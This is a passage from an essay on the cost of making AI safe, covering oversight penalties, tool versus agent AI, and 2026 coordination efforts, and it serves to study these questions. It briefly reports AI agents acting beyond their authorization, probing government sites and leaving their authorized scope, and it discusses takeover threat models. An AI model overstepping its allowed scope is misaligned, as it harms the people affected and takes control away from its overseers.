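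The essay concludes that society has a good chance of coping with a 10 per cent gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, but probably couldn't cope with a tenfold one. Informal pressure might be enough for a small gap, since many engineers would rather work on projects they think benefit humanity, which makes unsafe projects slightly harder to carry out. A large gap would require something closer to nuclear disarmament. Raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10 to 90 per cent would therefore matter more than raising it from 1 to 10 per cent, while the last few percentage points would matter much less.

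Christiano (2015) called a 5 per cent loss of efficiency "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He imagined two projects racing to take over the world, where the more productive one wins and productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of about two. A project with a 5 per cent disadvantage would still win about 48 per cent of the time. A project half as productive would win about 24 per cent of the time, and one a tenth as productive would win only 1 per cent. He also warned that people may say a safe method is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent.

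Human oversight is a disadvantage that grows as AI gets faster. If an AI takes an hour to do a job and a person takes five minutes to check it, checking adds about 8 per cent to the time. If a later AI does the job in five minutes, the same check doubles the time. If the AI needs only ten seconds, checking makes the job take 31 times as long.

People who insist on understanding an AI's work can also lose whole kinds of work it could do. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it and give up many of the things the AI could do for them. A competitor who accepts such designs may end up with better accelerators.

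### Why the speed of progress changes the answer

A safe but less efficient AI is easier to accept if the first developer of very capable AI will be far ahead of everyone else. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* gives the example of an AI that could take over the world in one week, or in ten weeks if its developers used a safe version that was ten times less efficient. The extra nine weeks would matter only if a rival were close behind.

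You can work out how far ahead the careful developer has to be. Suppose a rival's unrestricted AI would take a time T to carry out some decisive task, and the safe AI takes k times as long. If the careful developer starts L earlier, it finishes first when

kT < L + T, which is the same as L > (k − 1)T.

With a tenfold penalty, a task that would take the rival a week requires a head start of nine weeks. A task that would take the rival a year requires a head start of nine years, which no developer is likely to have. With a penalty of only 10 per cent, about five weeks would be enough even for the year-long task.

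If progress is gradual, there may be no single decisive task. Thousands of companies and governments would use AI for everyday work over many years, and each would have to decide whether to pay extra for a safe system. A limited AI that could win a short race might then lose to cheaper systems.

AI safety researchers often assume that AI will improve very suddenly because they want their plans to work in the worst case. The commenter on Yudkowsky's entry pointed out that this assumption can be too optimistic about how efficient an AI needs to be, since a developer who expects to be far ahead can tolerate an inefficient one. A cautious planner would need a system that stays safe if AI improves suddenly and is efficient enough to compete if it doesn't.

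Yudkowsky therefore requires a limited AI to be able to carry out one pivotal act, while Christiano requires it to be good enough at ordinary work that people don't replace it.

### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that a ban on AI that acts would be very unstable, because such agents have two advantages over tools that only advise. They are more useful, since people want things done, not just good advice on how to do them. They can also become more intelligent, because choosing actions is part of learning well.

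Gwern uses share trading to show how human supervision can make an AI less useful. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, engineers can never make it more than twice as fast without removing the supervisor. A competing program with no supervisor doesn't have this limit.

The history of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as a team, shows how the human contribution can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the people on the other team made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. People's main remaining job was to prepare opening moves.

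The argument about learning starts from the claim that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose to only display an answer. When acting would help, the agent can do better. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when its actions don't help.

The advantage can be large when an AI is choosing experiments. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic at one of 1,000 possible doses. If an AI has to choose ten doses to test before seeing any results, the best it can do is spread them evenly, which leaves about 90 possibilities. If it can choose each dose after seeing the last result, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time. Each test then halves the range, so ten are enough to find the exact dose, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

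However, much of what Gwern counts as action happens inside the computer, such as choosing which part of a text to concentrate on, how long to work on a problem, or which examples to learn from. An AI that only displays answers could do all of these. It could also suggest the next dose for a chemist to test, although this would be slower. The argument about learning is therefore strongest against tools that can't make choices even about their own calculations, and weaker against an oracle that makes such choices but never acts outside its computer.

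The economic argument has held up better. By 2026, companies were selling agents that wrote software and did research, even though some agents had done things they weren't authorized to do. Customers evidently wanted the work enough to accept some risk, but they might not accept greater risks, and a law might still change what they buy.

### Byrnes's case for stopping at oracles

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Gwern in a forum post that he offered with low confidence. He assumed that people already knew how to build honest, non-manipulative oracles, and asked whether competition would make such oracles pointless.

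His main reply was that people will eventually have to coordinate, whatever kind of safe AI they build. An AI that avoids large side effects will be less effective at some tasks, so somebody will always have a reason to try a more dangerous design. If humanity has to agree to stop somewhere, it could stop at oracles, which could help people invent things and think more clearly. Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, similarly wrote that solving the problem of controlling AI only delays the need for global coordination, though he thought the delay was still very valuable.

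Byrnes also thought that a world of oracles would make coordination easier. A dishonest employee might turn a safe agent into a dangerous one by deleting the code that makes it ask for permission. Turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work, though he wasn't sure how much.

An agreement would also have a simple rule, that an AGI may do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen". Outside auditors would have at least some chance of checking this. They would find it much harder to check whether an agent's effects on the world were small enough. Byrnes wanted to ban only very general AI that acts on the world, not all robots and automated systems, and he expected other safety measures to remain necessary.

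If an oracle isn't capable enough, people could ask it how to build a better one or how to design a safe agent. This answers the complaint that oracles are a dead end, but actually building the agent would weaken the rule.

Several readers objected, and one noted that people can keep a formal role in a decision and still do whatever the AI recommends. For example, some military robots locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always trust the robot, giving it a gun changes little except who pulls the trigger. An auditor could confirm that an AI only displays text and still not know whether anybody thinks before acting on it.

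The same reader doubted that governments could enforce a boundary between narrow AI and AGI. A company that has profited from a series of upgrades will want the next one and will argue that the system is still narrow, and there is no agreed test for whether it is.

Developers have since turned language models into agents by running them in a loop, and somebody could do the same with Scientist AI. This weakens Byrnes's argument about the technological barrier. In 2022, Byrnes added a note saying that the post contained some errors and certainly didn't reflect his current thinking, so the screen-only rule shouldn't be read as his present view. An agreement needs a limit that outsiders can check, and the rule is still a useful example of one.

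Stopping early would at least avoid having to reverse course later. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano described a society in which AI systems with conflicting goals do nearly all the work. His best guess was that the systems would achieve their goals, because they would greatly outnumber people. Taking the work back from them would be difficult, partly because people would have no equally efficient replacement.

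### Turning a cost penalty into a delay

Because AI gets cheaper so quickly, we can also think of a cost penalty as a delay. A safe system that costs too much today may be affordable next year, although unsafe systems will also be cheaper by then.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If the price falls by a factor of f each year, a safe system that costs k times as much as an unsafe one reaches the unsafe system's present price after

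log k / log f years.

For a tenfold penalty, this is one year if f is 10, and about 1.43 years, or 17 months, if f is 5.

| Safe system's cost compared with an unsafe one | Delay if prices fall 10 times a year | Delay if prices fall 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 15 days | 22 days |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 5.2 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 17 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 34 months |

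A hundredfold penalty sounds less hopeless when expressed as a delay of two or three years, but other developers would keep improving their models during that time. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and modify, were about four months behind closed ones. A safe system that was a year or more behind the best closed models would therefore be 8 to 13 months behind open models, which nobody can keep restricted.

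The leading developer could give up its four-month lead to make its AI safer. At these rates, the lead would offset safety measures that multiply costs by about 1.7 to 2.2. If safety raised costs by more than this, the developer would fall behind the open models, unless it could outspend their users or its customers valued safety enough to pay the difference.

This comparison is rough for several reasons. Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of using AI, while Edwards and Emberson measured when open models reach a similar level of ability. A company's price can fall because it accepts a smaller profit rather than because the AI costs less to run. Open models might also be further behind or closer in the abilities that matter most for safety.

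The calculation works best when the penalty is extra computing, for example to have a second AI check every answer. It doesn't work for human oversight, because wages don't fall by a factor of five each year. It also doesn't apply when a restriction makes a task impossible. For example, an oracle that may only display text can't respond to a two-second cyberattack, however far the price of computing falls.

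Safe systems also stay 12 to 17 months behind unsafe ones for as long as they cost ten times as much and prices keep falling at the same rate. If AI speeds up its own development and prices start falling by a factor of 100 a year, the delay shrinks to six months, but unsafe systems then improve as much in those six months as they previously did in 12 to 17.

A one-off cost is easier to bear than a recurring one. If researchers spend a billion dollars finding a safe design that is as cheap to run as an unsafe one, they can publish it, and other developers can use it without paying for the research again. This is part of the attraction of using AI for safety research, since the AI doing the research can be slow and expensive as long as the design it finds is not.

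### How much coordination was there in 2026?

If people can agree not to use unsafe AI, a safe system doesn't have to match the price of an unsafe one. The events of 2026 give some idea of how much developers would voluntarily sacrifice for safety.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its policy for handling dangerous AI. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to Christiano's concern, because even a company that worried about safety didn't want to accept the disadvantage of pausing alone.

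Developers did pause later in the year, mostly after alarming incidents. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

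These decisions show that some delays are possible despite competition. But by the calculation above, a two-week delay is equivalent to a cost penalty of only 6 to 9 per cent. Christiano thought society could handle a gap of about that size, but a tenfold penalty would require a delay of a year or more.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more lasting coordination. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Evaluators might find problems sooner, but a company could still gain an advantage by moving ahead while others wait. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though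 his company had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

On 29 September, six American technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as self-policing, and it is not legally enforceable. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, according to Axios, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November.

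An incident channel could help the two countries avoid a panic, and a dialogue could lead to an agreement, but neither limits what anyone may build. The coordination of 2026 was therefore better than Yudkowsky's pessimism might suggest, though far too weak to keep people from using an unsafe AI that cost a tenth as much as a safe one.

### Using AI to verify an agreement

A stronger agreement is difficult partly because each side fears the other will secretly break it. Forethought has suggested that a narrow AI could help by checking that everyone complies. Anthropic has called for a pause that laboratories can verify, which would require some way of checking compliance.

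To find out whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, an inspector might need records that also reveal secrets, such as military work or a company's best ideas. Two countries could instead agree on a small AI that reads the records and outputs only whether the owner has complied. The records would never leave the data centre. Like Alice's proof checker, this system would be useful because people had agreed beforehand what its single bit of output meant.

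Each country might suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the AI inspector. They could reduce this risk by each training their own inspector and requiring data centres to pass both. Hiding a flaw in its own inspector would not help a country cheat, because the other country's inspector would still examine the records. Using two inspectors would also produce more false alarms. If each independently raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of inspections, an honest data centre would fail at least one almost 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²), and people would need a fair way to investigate these failures.

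Imperfect inspections can still discourage cheating. If each monthly inspection had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a secret project, a year-long project would have a 93 per cent chance of being found before it finished (1 − 0.8¹²), while a two-month project would have a 36 per cent chance. Inspections therefore work better when dangerous AI takes a long time to build. The countries would still have to decide in advance how to respond to violations.

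An undeclared data centre is a larger gap. An AI could look for one by comparing satellite pictures, electricity use and chip sales, but a small project would be easy to miss. The problem would grow as training became more efficient. If the computing needed to train a dangerous model fell as fast as the price of using AI, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in 12 to 17 months. An agreement that allowed anyone to use up to 10,000 chips without inspection would then have to lower its limit, and inspectors would have to watch many more places.

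Christiano's competitiveness criterion largely doesn't apply to an AI inspector. It applies to a safe AI that has to replace unsafe ones in the market, where a tenfold penalty could be ruinous. Governments would buy an inspector for one job, and might gladly pay ten times as much for one they could trust. The inspector also wouldn't need to act freely in the world, since people could decide what to do about each alarm.

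But an inspector can only help enforce an agreement that governments are willing to make. The inspector would matter if fear of cheating was the main thing stopping them, because removing that fear could lead to an agreement that changes what every developer is allowed to build. If governments refused because they wanted the most powerful AI for themselves, there would be no agreement to enforce, however good the inspector was.
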